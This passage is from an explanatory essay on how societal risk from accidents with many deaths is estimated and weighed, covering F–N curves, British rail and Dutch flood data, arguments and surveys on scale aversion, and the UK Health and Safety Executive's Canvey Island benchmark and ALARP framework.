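| 5 | 18 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

The left-hand side of the curve is based on dozens of accidents, but everything beyond 13 deaths is based on three: Hither Green in 1967, Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. One more accident of that size can change the estimates. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) covered the years up to 1997 and was awaiting publication when the Ladbroke Grove collision killed 31 people. Evans had to raise the estimates of current and future deaths.

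An F–N curve built from old records can also exaggerate the present danger. The rate of these accidents per train-kilometre fell by about 7.4% a year over the whole period, while the average number of deaths per accident showed no clear trend. Evans therefore estimated only 0.17 fatal accidents a year for 2019, about a ninth of the long-run average. If the mix of accident sizes has stayed the same, the expected average interval between accidents with 30 or more deaths has risen from 18 years to about 155. But a curve built only from 2008 to 2019 would be zero everywhere, because there were no fatal accidents of this kind in those years. In *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, Evans compared estimates from recent data with those from long-term trends and preferred the trends.

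For Dutch floods there are too few events even for that. Jonkman and colleagues needed F–N curves for every dike ring but had detailed calculations for only three. Those three roughly followed an exponential curve, so the researchers assumed the same shape everywhere:

F(N) = P × e^(−N/m)

P is the yearly probability of a flood, and m is the average number of deaths if one happens. For the Hoeksche Waard, with a flood probability of 1 in 2,000 and an average of 332 deaths, the formula gives a flood with 1,000 or more deaths about once in 41,000 years, a figure no record could confirm. The researchers expected the method to be better at comparing dike rings than at estimating the true level of risk. For Dutch chemical plants, they reported that the choice of model and engineering judgement could shift the contours of individual risk by orders of magnitude. The government responded by prescribing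 a single model, which makes the results comparable but not necessarily correct.

British railways are one of the few cases where the two approaches can be compared. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, has a model that estimates the causes and consequences of about 130 kinds of accident. For collisions between trains and road vehicles, which are fairly frequent and usually kill one or two people, the model's estimates of yearly deaths have been within about 30% of Evans's. For train collisions, derailments and overruns, the model's estimates have been 1.4 to 2.6 times Evans's.

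From 2008 to 2019 the model implied roughly 30 deaths in accidents of the second kind, and there were none. If the model spreads those deaths over many small accidents, the record is strong evidence against it. But a type of disaster that killed 250 people once a century on average would also add 2.5 expected deaths a year, and there would be an 89% chance of no such disaster in twelve years.

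## Should one accident with a thousand deaths count for more than a thousand with one?

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman compares two hazards he first described in 1987. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance of killing all 5,000 people in its neighbourhood within the next decade. Both come to 50 expected deaths a year. Sandman thinks the public would probably accept A and certainly not B.

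The size of the accident is only one possible reason. Sandman uses "outrage" to mean how upsetting a risk is, regardless of the harm it is likely to do, and lists many things that raise it. A risk is more upsetting if it is catastrophic rather than chronic, but also if it is unfair, exotic, dreaded or under someone else's control. Hazard B is less fair than Hazard A. Each resident it threatens has a 10% chance of being killed within the decade, or about 1 in 100 a year. Hazard A's 50 deaths a year, spread over the American population of 1987, give each person a risk of about 1 in 5 million a year.

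For a cleaner comparison, suppose Hazard A kills 50 residents of the same neighbourhood each year, one at a time. Each resident then has a 10% risk over the decade under either hazard, and the main remaining difference is whether the deaths happen together.

### What counts as scale aversion

Scale aversion means treating one accident with N deaths as worse than N accidents with one death each. A person who gives weight w(N) to an accident with N deaths is scale-averse if w(N) is greater than N × w(1), and scale-neutral if the two are equal.

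Economists usually define a closely related idea, catastrophe aversion, by the total number of deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) compare situations with the same expected number of deaths. One situation is more catastrophic than another if it shifts probability from moderate death tolls to very low and very high ones. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic situation.

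The two definitions mostly agree about rare accidents, but they can differ when the total is certain. Suppose a country will lose exactly 1,000 people this year, either in one accident or in a thousand. The two cases are equivalent under the economists' definition, because the total is 1,000 either way. A scale-averse person would still prefer the thousand separate accidents. Limit lines on F–N diagrams apply to accidents rather than yearly totals, so the first definition suits them better.

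The same example shows that scale aversion differs from aversion to uncertainty, because its probabilities are known. The two are easy to confuse because the chance of a rare disaster is usually uncertain. Someone might fear Hazard B because the true chance could be 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 10. That is a good reason to be cautious about the estimated frequency, but it would apply equally to a poorly understood hazard that could kill only one person. Uncertainty also doesn't always make people more cautious. Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments with losses and unlikely events, most people preferred unknown probabilities to known ones.

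Dread of a particular kind of death is also separate from scale aversion. People may fear radiation more than car crashes even if each kills one person at a time. To test for scale aversion, we have to keep the cause the same and compare, say, one train crash that kills 30 people with 30 train crashes that kill one person each.

Concern for indirect damage is harder to separate from concern for the deaths themselves, because large accidents often cause more such damage. An explosion that kills 1,000 people may also destroy homes, close an industry and bring down a government. Someone can object to those effects without thinking that each death counts for more. Most arguments for giving large accidents extra weight are about these indirect effects.

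### What a slope implies

A limit line with slope α has a weight for large accidents built into it. Take a hazard with only one possible accident, which kills N people with a yearly frequency f. The line requires that f be no more than C/N^α, which is the same as

f × N^α ≤ C

So the line counts one accident with N deaths as equivalent to N^α accidents with one death each, which gives each of the N deaths a weight of N^(α−1). For hazards with accidents of several sizes, the line does not simply add up these weights, as explained in "Why limit lines on an F–N diagram can contradict themselves".

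TU Delft calls a slope of 1 "risk neutral" and a slope of 2 "risk averse", and gives public aversion to large numbers of deaths as the motive for the steeper line. Applied to Sandman's two hazards, the weights are as follows:

| Slope α | One accident with 5,000 deaths counts as | Hazard B compared with Hazard A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 single deaths | Equally bad |
| 1.1 | 11,700 single deaths | 2.3 times as bad |
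| 1.5 | 354,000 single deaths | 71 times as bad |
| 2 | 25 million single deaths | 5,000 times as bad |

At a slope of 2, which the Dutch chose for chemical plants, Hazard B is as bad as 250,000 separate deaths a year. A government that took this literally would let up to 2.5 million people die one at a time over a decade to remove a 1 in 10 chance of losing 5,000. It is hard to believe anyone would accept that trade. A mild preference against Hazard B is much easier to defend, but it corresponds to a slope only slightly above 1.

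### Arguments for extra weight

One argument is that deaths concentrated in one place can also destroy a community. A neighbourhood has things that belong to no single resident, such as a school, a local history and a network of people who know and help each other. Scattered deaths leave these in place, whereas Hazard B would destroy them along with everyone who could rebuild them. If a community has value beyond the lives of its members, 5,000 deaths in one place are worse than 5,000 scattered ones.

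This seems right, but it depends on the share of a community that dies, which N does not measure. An accident with 200 deaths could destroy a village of 250 people, while a plane crash that kills 200 passengers from all over the world destroys no community.

Deaths that come together can even be better for the survivors. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die and a 3 in 4 chance that nobody does. Either way, each person's risk is 1 in 4 and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought that society should encourage the family to take the same plane.

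The American president and vice president, by contrast, fly separately. If each flight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, separate flights would nearly double the chance of losing at least one of them, but would cut the chance of losing both from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. They accept the higher chance of losing one because the country needs one of them to govern. In both examples, the best choice depends on how the people rely on each other.

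A large accident can exceed the capacity of hospitals and rescue teams, so that people die who would have lived if they had been hurt in a smaller one. A proper estimate of the death toll, N, already includes these people, so giving the accident extra weight because of them would count them twice. The accident may also delay treatment for other patients, and any resulting deaths can be included in N too.

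The political argument is that many deaths at once can damage the institutions meant to protect people. In *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, the Health and Safety Executive describes risks that could provoke a "socio-political response" and have adverse repercussions for Parliament or the government of the day. Its examples are nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms. Societal concerns can arise without an accident that kills many people, as they have over genetic modification, and the regulator treats societal risk as only one part of these concerns. A political response to a disaster can also do good if it leads to rules that prevent later deaths.

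After a major accident, people may also stop believing an operator's assurances and avoid a technology that would have benefited them. How much trust they lose depends heavily on why the accident happened and whether anyone concealed the danger, so a cover-up after one death might damage trust more than an honest account of twenty deaths.

The argument for giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths is stronger for the largest disasters. In an example reported by Rheinberger and Treich, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one in a million chance that 200 million people die with a certainty that 200 people die. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases. Sunstein holds that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200, and that cost-benefit analysis should reflect this. The premise is plausible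 because a country could hardly function after such a loss. But it doesn't follow that an accident with 100 deaths is more than ten times as bad as one with 10, and limit lines for industrial plants mostly deal with accidents of that size.

### Counting the indirect harm separately

An analysis can account for each of these harms separately. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed a model of this kind in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980). It uses one preference model for the direct, personal impact of deaths and another for their indirect impact on society, then combines the two.

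Indirect harm is hard to estimate, so a steep slope could be a reasonable substitute if the extra weight it gave were about the right size. At a slope of 2, however, the extra weight on an accident with N deaths is N² − N, which implies that indirect harm is 9 times the direct harm for 10 deaths and 999 times for 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich report that the American Environmental Protection Agency valued the prevention of one expected death at about $8 million. On that basis, an accident with 1,000 deaths would do $8 billion of direct harm and nearly $8 trillion of indirect harm, or more than 40% of what the American economy then produced in a year. Some accidents might do that much damage, but a death toll of 1,000 does not make it likely.

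Once we have counted the indirect harm, we still have to weigh the deaths themselves. Dying is no worse for a person because 999 others die in the same accident. At a slope of 2, however, reducing an accident's toll from 1,000 to 999 counts for 1,000² − 999², or 1,999, times as much as saving the only victim of a small accident. Rheinberger and Treich find that a rule for judging social welfare can respond to the bunching of deaths only if it makes the value of what happens to one person depend on how others fare. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not do this, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money.

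Giving extra weight to large accidents can also lead to a choice that is worse for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people must live with one of two hazards. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing them all. The second gives each of them a separate 2 in 1,000 chance of death each year. At a slope of 2, the first counts as 1,000 single deaths a year and the second as 2, so the second ranks as better even though it doubles everyone's risk. This breaks the Pareto principle, which favours any option that is better for everyone. The residents might still choose the second hazard if they cared enough about their town's survival. But we can count the loss of the town separately and keep the weight on each death the same.

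### Accidents as signals

Most earlier proposals set the social cost of an accident that kills N people at N^α, and a common view was that α should be greater than 1. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) drew on a number of empirical studies to argue that no function of N alone, including this one, adequately describes an accident's effect on society. Part of their explanation is that accidents are signals, so people respond to what an accident suggests about the future as well as to the deaths it has caused.

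Suppose a valve fails in one of 500 identical chemical plants and kills one worker. Engineers had put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, but the investigation finds a design flaw that makes it 1 in 1,000. The expected rate across all the plants rises from one failure every 200 years to one every two years. If a coach crashes because its driver fell asleep, 40 people might die and investigators might learn almost nothing new. A formula based on the number of deaths would rank the coach crash as far worse, though the valve failure could have much larger consequences for its industry. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it changed American nuclear regulation and public opinion for decades.

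This is a good argument against using N^α to predict social impact, but it does not show that signals are always harmful. The valves were just as dangerous before the accident, and the signal gives the operators a chance to replace them. Only some of the effects are harmful, such as needless fear or the closure of safe plants. An analyst would have to estimate those effects case by case, which is difficult before an accident happens. A regulator who wants a fixed rule may therefore still prefer to use the number of deaths, which engineers can estimate in advance.

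### Equal risks and the chance of many deaths

Scale aversion can also conflict with fairness. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that a preference for sharing risk equally when other things are the same conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Making individual risks equal can conflict with avoiding larger accidents. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is certain to live. It seems fairer to give each a 50% risk of death. If the two risks are independent, there is then a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person dies and a 25% chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is still 1, but two deaths are now possible.

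The same thing happens with less extreme risks. Let p₁ be the higher risk and p₂ the lower one, and suppose a safety measure moves an amount δ from the first person to the second. The chance that both die changes from p₁p₂ to (p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ), an increase of

δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

If the measure narrows the gap between the two people's risks without reversing it, the chance that both die rises. The chance that nobody dies rises by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice as much. A person who always wants the more equal split, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must therefore prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. Keeney called this attitude "risk prone".

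The result holds for any number of people at independent risk, but it concerns small accidents. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the chance of ten or more deaths is only about 1 in 9 million. Sharing the risk equally makes the toll less predictable but creates little danger of a disaster.

### Fairness before and after the event

The philosopher John Broome soon found a gap in Keeney's account of fairness. As Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, explains, Keeney's approach considers only the number of deaths. It is therefore indifferent between condemning one particular person and tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies. Most people would think the coin toss fairer. Sarin compared four arrangements, each with one expected death:

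| Arrangement | Risk to each person | Chance of two deaths | Do both share the same fate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular person dies | 1 and 0 | 0 | Never |
| A coin toss decides who dies | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| The risks are independent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | Half the time |
| Both live or both die | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | Always |

With the coin toss, the risks are equal and two deaths are impossible, so fairness is compatible with avoiding large accidents. Some real hazards are similar. If a chemical plant stands between two villages, the wind may determine which one a gas cloud reaches, and the cloud will rarely reach both.

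The coin toss is fair only beforehand (ex ante). Afterwards (ex post), one person is dead and the other alive. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, also treat these as two separate kinds of equity. People who care mainly about equal outcomes should favour the last arrangement, in which both people share the same fate, although it has the highest chance of two deaths. The conflict that Keeney found therefore remains for equality of outcomes.

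Sarin's model gives separate weights to the number of deaths, equal outcomes and equal risks. In an example where the harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, the shared fate ranks first, independent risks second and the coin toss third if the weight on equal outcomes is more than a quarter of the weight on deaths. If it is less, the order is reversed. The coin toss never ranks below condemning one particular person.

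A preference for the coin toss is also hard to reconcile with expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. If it is equally bad for either person to die, the theory gives a coin toss between the two deaths the same value as either death. Someone who prefers the toss must therefore value the procedure as well as its results. Sarin keeps ex ante fairness out of the expected-utility calculation for this reason and considers it in a later step.

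In *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, Fishburn and Sarin (1991) added the question of how deaths are distributed among groups. Ten deaths could all occur in one of ten villages, or one could occur in each. The total is the same, and each villager's risk can also be the same if every village is equally likely to be the one affected. They treat this distribution separately from how bad it is for a given number of people to die. Their approach represents the worry about lost communities more directly than raising the number of deaths, N, to a power.

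### When fairer risks are also less catastrophic

Keeney's result assumes that deaths are independent, which is seldom true of the hazards that could kill many people. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their main example, two people have independent risks of 50% and 25%, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A policy then gives each of them a risk of 37.5%. Its effect on the chance of two deaths depends on how the new risks are linked:

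| Link between the new risks | Correlation | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|
| They never die together | −0.6 | 0 |
| Slightly negative | −0.07 | 12.5% |
| Independent | 0 | 14.1% |
| They always die together | 1 | 37.5% |

Keeney's conflict appears in the last two rows. In the first row the policy equalises the risks and removes the chance of two deaths, and in the second it equalises them without raising that chance. Bernard and colleagues prove that, for two people, equalising the risks always makes the situation more catastrophic if the correlation stays the same or rises. The conflict disappears only if the correlation falls far enough.

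For larger groups, the correlation between each pair of people does not settle the matter. In another of their examples, three people have risks that are uncorrelated in every pair, both before and after a transfer that makes two of the risks more equal. The transfer raises the variance of the death toll from 0.625 to 0.75, so a regulator who used the variance as a measure of catastrophe would reject it, even though it eliminates a 1 in 8 chance that all three die.

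The researchers also describe how a policy could make risks both fairer and more catastrophic. A better navigation system might narrow the gap in accident risk between skilled and unskilled drivers. But if every car has the same software, one bug could make them all crash on the same day.

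## What surveys and experiments show about scale aversion

TU Delft's textbook justifies a slope of 2 by the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested whether people have this aversion by asking them to choose between hazards or safety programmes. Most results suggest they don't. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list from choices about human lives, three show aversion to catastrophes, three are mixed, and 13 show the opposite, a preference for the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls. But some of these tests are much weaker than others, so the details of each choice matter more than the count.

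### Rail and road safety in Britain

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend on safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, reported that people valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads, but that the possibility of large accidents contributed nothing to the difference. They found this even though accidents with ten or more deaths could be expected to account for about half of all deaths on the Underground.

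*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), a later account, gives the exact questions. In early 1994, researchers asked 222 people in focus groups whether they agreed that 25–30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, and 67% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed may have thought the two equally bad, so the researchers also offered a choice between two schemes with the same cost. One would prevent 25–30 deaths in large Underground accidents over 25 years, and the other would prevent the same number in small accidents. The scheme for small accidents was the choice of 46%, while 23% chose the scheme for large accidents and 31% thought the schemes equally good.

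People with a preference then said how many small accidents the second scheme would have to prevent to be as good as the first. On average, their answers implied that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that this average was misleading. Suppose half of a group values preventing a death in a large accident twice as much as preventing one in a small accident, and the other half does the reverse. The group has no overall preference, but the average of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, whichever kind of accident is the numerator. A method without this fault gave 0.79.

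Some people preferred the small-accident scheme because they doubted that money could prevent large Underground accidents, since each has a unique and unpredictable cause. They were in effect rejecting the assumption that both schemes would save the same number of lives, so their preference had little to do with how bad they thought the deaths were.

In 2006 a much larger pair of surveys, with 1,033 people interviewed at home and 1,957 online, compared programmes that would each prevent ten rail deaths over ten years. The value of preventing a death, relative to that of a passenger in a single-fatality train accident, was 1.18 for a large collision and 1.11 for a large accident with a fire in a tunnel. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found that the value of preventing a death was not significantly higher for accidents with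 several deaths. If we take the 1.18 ratio at face value and assume that the collision kills ten people, the slope is about 1.07, whereas a slope of 2 would give a ratio of 10.

### Dread and the value of preventing a death

Many people fear a train crash or a fire in a public place more than an ordinary road accident. The Health and Safety Executive commissioned three studies of "dread risks" to find out whether such fears should affect spending on safety. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports all three.

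A team from Newcastle worked with 78 people in four British cities. Each person had to accept a small extra risk of death, such as 10 in 50 million, from one of two causes, and then say how large that risk could become before they would switch to the other. In the first round, they knew only how common each cause of death was. In the second, they also knew what the causes were, so the change in their answers measured dread. People clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning, but showed little or no dread of pedestrian accidents.

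The team then examined how dread had affected the values people gave in earlier surveys. It found that the low frequency of train accidents and fires in public places roughly cancelled the effect of dread, because people give less priority to a risk that is already very small. The team concluded that the government should use the same value, £1.38 million in 2004 prices, for preventing a death from any of the causes studied.

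In the second study, researchers from East Anglia, Durham and Queen Mary, London, asked people to judge as citizens rather than for their own safety. The options differed in the number of deaths prevented (10, 15, 25 or 50), the victims' ages, how long they suffered before death and who was to blame. People gave priority to victims under 40, to victims who suffered for years and to those who were not at fault. They also gave preventing rail deaths much higher priority than preventing deaths in cars, but the questions described the car drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths. When the researchers used their statistical model to adjust for this difference in blame, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a death in a car.

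Neither study tested scale aversion directly. A programme that prevents 50 deaths could prevent one accident that kills 50 people or 50 accidents that kill one person each, and people can't tell which from the number of deaths alone. In the third study, a literature review, the economist Michael Spackman suggested that people may care about the size of accidents as citizens even if they care less about it as travellers thinking of their own safety. But the Underground researchers asked people how a public body should spend its safety budget, which is a question for citizens, and found no scale aversion.

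### Officials, experts and the public

Some of the strongest evidence for scale aversion comes from *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards* (Hubert, Barny and Moatti, 1991), which surveyed 23 decision-makers in the Lyon area of France about industrial risks. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the officials started from a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten deaths and gave the probabilities at which accidents with 100 and 1,000 deaths would be equally bad. A scale-neutral person would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The officials' answers showed a strong aversion to catastrophes. The sample included most of the area's decision-makers, so it is good evidence about Lyon but limited evidence about officials in general. Rheinberger and Treich add that people responsible for local safety may have had other constraints in mind.

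Britain's railways also used expert judgement of this kind. In 1994 British Rail began to value preventing a death at £2 million if a hazard threatened many people who had little control over it, 2.8 times the value it used for accidents such as a single death on a platform. The multiplier came from people with long experience of safety decisions, who considered the potential for catastrophe along with dread, blame and other factors. The rail industry dropped the distinction in 2003, after the surveys of the public failed to support it.

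Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2013) asked 453 members of the public in Sweden and 194 administrators in fire and rescue services to act as policy-makers and compare two projects that would save the same number of lives. One project would prevent many small accidents and the other would prevent one large accident. The public's most common choice was the project for small accidents, though many people thought the two equally good. About 40% of the administrators chose each project, and the other 20% had no preference. The administrators were more concerned about large accidents than the public was, but as a group they didn't favour preventing the large accident over the small ones.

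Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, studied 87 people in Sweden with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management. Each person adjusted one gamble with lives until it seemed as bad to them as another. From a chain of such answers, the researchers worked out how much worse each additional death made an accident, from 0 to 1,000 deaths. For most people, each additional death added less than the one before.

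*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) used two tasks with 1 to 100 possible deaths and found no aversion to large accidents among hazard experts or lay people. In the road accident task, the answers fitted a weight of N^0.84 for an accident with N deaths, so an accident with six deaths would count as about 4.5 single deaths. The Lyon officials may have differed from these experts because they were responsible for real hazards in their own area, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

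### Why the results disagree

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a 1 in 3 chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 certain deaths under one, and a 1 in 3 chance of no deaths and a 2 in 3 chance of 600 under the other. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble, which is the more catastrophic option. Rheinberger and Treich report that dozens of replications have confirmed the effect.

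This makes it hard to draw conclusions from choices between a certain loss and a gamble. It is less of a problem for the Underground and Swedish surveys, where both options prevented deaths and neither was a gamble. If anything, a focus on lives saved should have made people more averse to catastrophes, but most still did not favour preventing large accidents.

Stating the probability of an accident separately from its death toll can make people appear scale-averse even if they don't believe that each death in a large accident matters more, because they may ignore how unlikely the accident is. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion to nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, but participants responded to the number of deaths and not to the probability. People also dread nuclear accidents specifically, so the result may not apply to large accidents with other causes.

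Studies also differ in whether their options have the same number of expected deaths. If they do, a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. To find out whether someone would accept extra deaths to avoid a large accident, researchers have to make the expected deaths unequal. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did this in 1984, when they asked several hundred students to choose between reducing the frequency of accidents with one death and that of accidents with 300. According to Rheinberger and Treich, more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though the other choice would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

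A preference for fairness can also be mistaken for an attitude to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Sharing it equally would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5% but leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have ten expected deaths, and all but one person chose to share equally. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal sharing gives a wider spread of death tolls. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal sharing and 2.96 with the other option, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice. People's choices also almost perfectly matched their views of which option was fairer, so the experiment is much better evidence about fairness than about attitudes to catastrophe.

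Similar questions can give opposite results. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face a separate 1 in 100 risk of death. Both options have an expected death toll of one, but the second makes several deaths possible. Of the 118 people asked, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

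All these choices were hypothetical, and some people answer such questions poorly. In a 2007 British survey about rail injuries, 240 of 1,098 people gave answers implying that an injury with no hospital visit and recovery within a week was worse than one with a night in hospital and a longer recovery. Experiments with real money avoid hypothetical choices, but they are not about deaths. In one, by Friedl and colleagues (2014), people paid more to insure against independent losses than against losses shared with others. This suggests that people prefer shared losses, but the reason may be that they dislike being poorer than others, which has no parallel in fatal accidents.

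### Psychic numbing

People's concern for each victim often falls as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call psychic numbing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that as the number of people at risk increased, their subjects became largely insensitive to how many lives a programme would save. They compared this to how people perceive physical stimuli such as brightness, where the same increase is less noticeable if the starting level is higher. Rheinberger and Treich cite Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) for the possibility that saving one more life can even reduce the value people place on a programme.

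People can also be insensitive to the size of a risk reduction when it concerns their own safety. A 1982 British survey asked 1,103 people what they would pay for a device that would reduce a driver's yearly risk of death by either 2 or 5 in 100,000, and for two similar reductions in the risk of a coach journey. Among those willing to pay something, more than a third offered the same amount for the smaller and larger reductions in both questions.

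Numbing is the opposite of scale aversion. With Rheinberger's weight of N^0.84, concern per victim is about 25% lower in an accident with six deaths than in an accident with one. Numbing could explain why so many studies find catastrophe acceptance, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to each death in a large accident. A person who felt no worse about 20,000 deaths than about 5,000 would probably see that as a failure of imagination. Correcting it would mean counting every death equally, which corresponds to a slope of 1. Justifying a steeper slope requires a further argument, such as the indirect harm discussed in the previous section.

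### Alarm after disasters

Huang and colleagues (2013) found that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, people living near a nuclear power station in China thought an accident there much more likely than before and the risk much less acceptable. This does not necessarily mean that they gave extra weight to each death in a large accident, because people can become more afraid of accidents just because they seem more likely.

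In late 1998, researchers asked 130 people in England and Wales about rail and road safety. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to give rail safety priority. The following year, the Ladbroke Grove train collision received heavy press coverage, so the Health and Safety Executive commissioned a similar survey of 150 people in the London commuter area. The share who wanted to prioritise rail because of large accidents was still only 23%.

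The value people put on preventing a rail death rose more, from 0.83 to 1.00 times the value for a road death. Among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by rail, it was 1.16. The crash may explain part of the rise, but so may the sampling, since the researchers made sure that at least 40% of the second group were regular rail users. Even then, very few people thought the size of rail accidents was a reason to spend more on preventing them.

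Carlsson and colleagues asked their Swedish respondents, members of the public and administrators, whether reducing public fear should take priority over saving more lives. One project would reduce the yearly risk of death from 5 to 1 in 100,000, and the public would know this. The other would reduce it only from 5 to 2, but the public would believe that it had fallen from 10 to 2. Large majorities of both groups chose the first project, though about a third of the administrators preferred the second.

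Together, the studies support the claim that disasters alarm people, but not that most people would accept more total deaths to have fewer large accidents. The British surveys found at most a small premium, far below what a slope of 2 implies. Regulators may still have good reasons to give large accidents extra weight, but they can't rely on a demonstrated public demand for it. This conclusion applies mainly to accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths, the range most of the studies covered. The section "Why extinction is not just a larger number of deaths" covers experiments on the loss of all humanity.

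## British limits for accidents with many deaths

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), limits both individual risk and how often a site may have an accident that kills many people. It based the individual limits mainly on risks that workers already accepted. The limit for accidents with many deaths comes from a political decision about a single place, Canvey Island.

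### How Canvey Island became a yardstick

Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary, in an area with oil refineries and large stores of dangerous substances. In the late 1970s, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied whether these installations could cause a major accident affecting people living nearby. The study led to safety improvements, after which HSE put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged that the remaining risk was just tolerable.

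In a 1991 study of the transport of dangerous substances, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances turned this judgement into a general upper limit for a local community of a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 500 deaths. This may describe the same risk as the figure of 1,500 casualties, since casualties usually include the injured. The committee drew a line with a slope of 1 through this point, giving no extra weight to large accidents, and used it to judge other ports. It also applied the line to major road and rail routes, so that no community beside a route would face a higher societal risk than Canvey's.

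The ministers had accepted Canvey's risk along with the benefits of its industry, and a smaller port would bring smaller benefits. The committee therefore calculated Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous cargo. If a port's risk was high for the tonnage it handled, the committee wanted a closer look at its safety measures, even if the risk was below the upper limit. The committee also multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne by Britain's total tonnage to get a national figure. It could not decide whether a risk above that figure would be intolerable, because the decision to accept the risk to one community did not settle how many communities in the country should bear a similar risk.

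### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

HSE developed its general framework for nuclear power stations in 1988. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator extended it to all the hazards it oversees. The framework has three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** HSE rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
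- **Tolerable:** The activity can continue if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it regularly.
- **Broadly acceptable:** HSE does not usually ask for more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

For individual risk, HSE kept its 1992 boundaries. The unacceptable region starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million.

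The framework combines a right to protection with a comparison of costs and benefits. The upper limit protects people even when preventing their deaths would cost more than the estimated benefit. Below that limit, cost can affect how far operators must reduce risk, but HSE expects them to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk.

HSE acknowledged that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 14,600 for workers in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,400 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. For most workplaces, the ALARP requirement therefore matters much more than the limit.

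Under ALARP, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The courts have never set an exact ratio. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for its inspectors and has since withdrawn, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover sites with large quantities of dangerous substances.)

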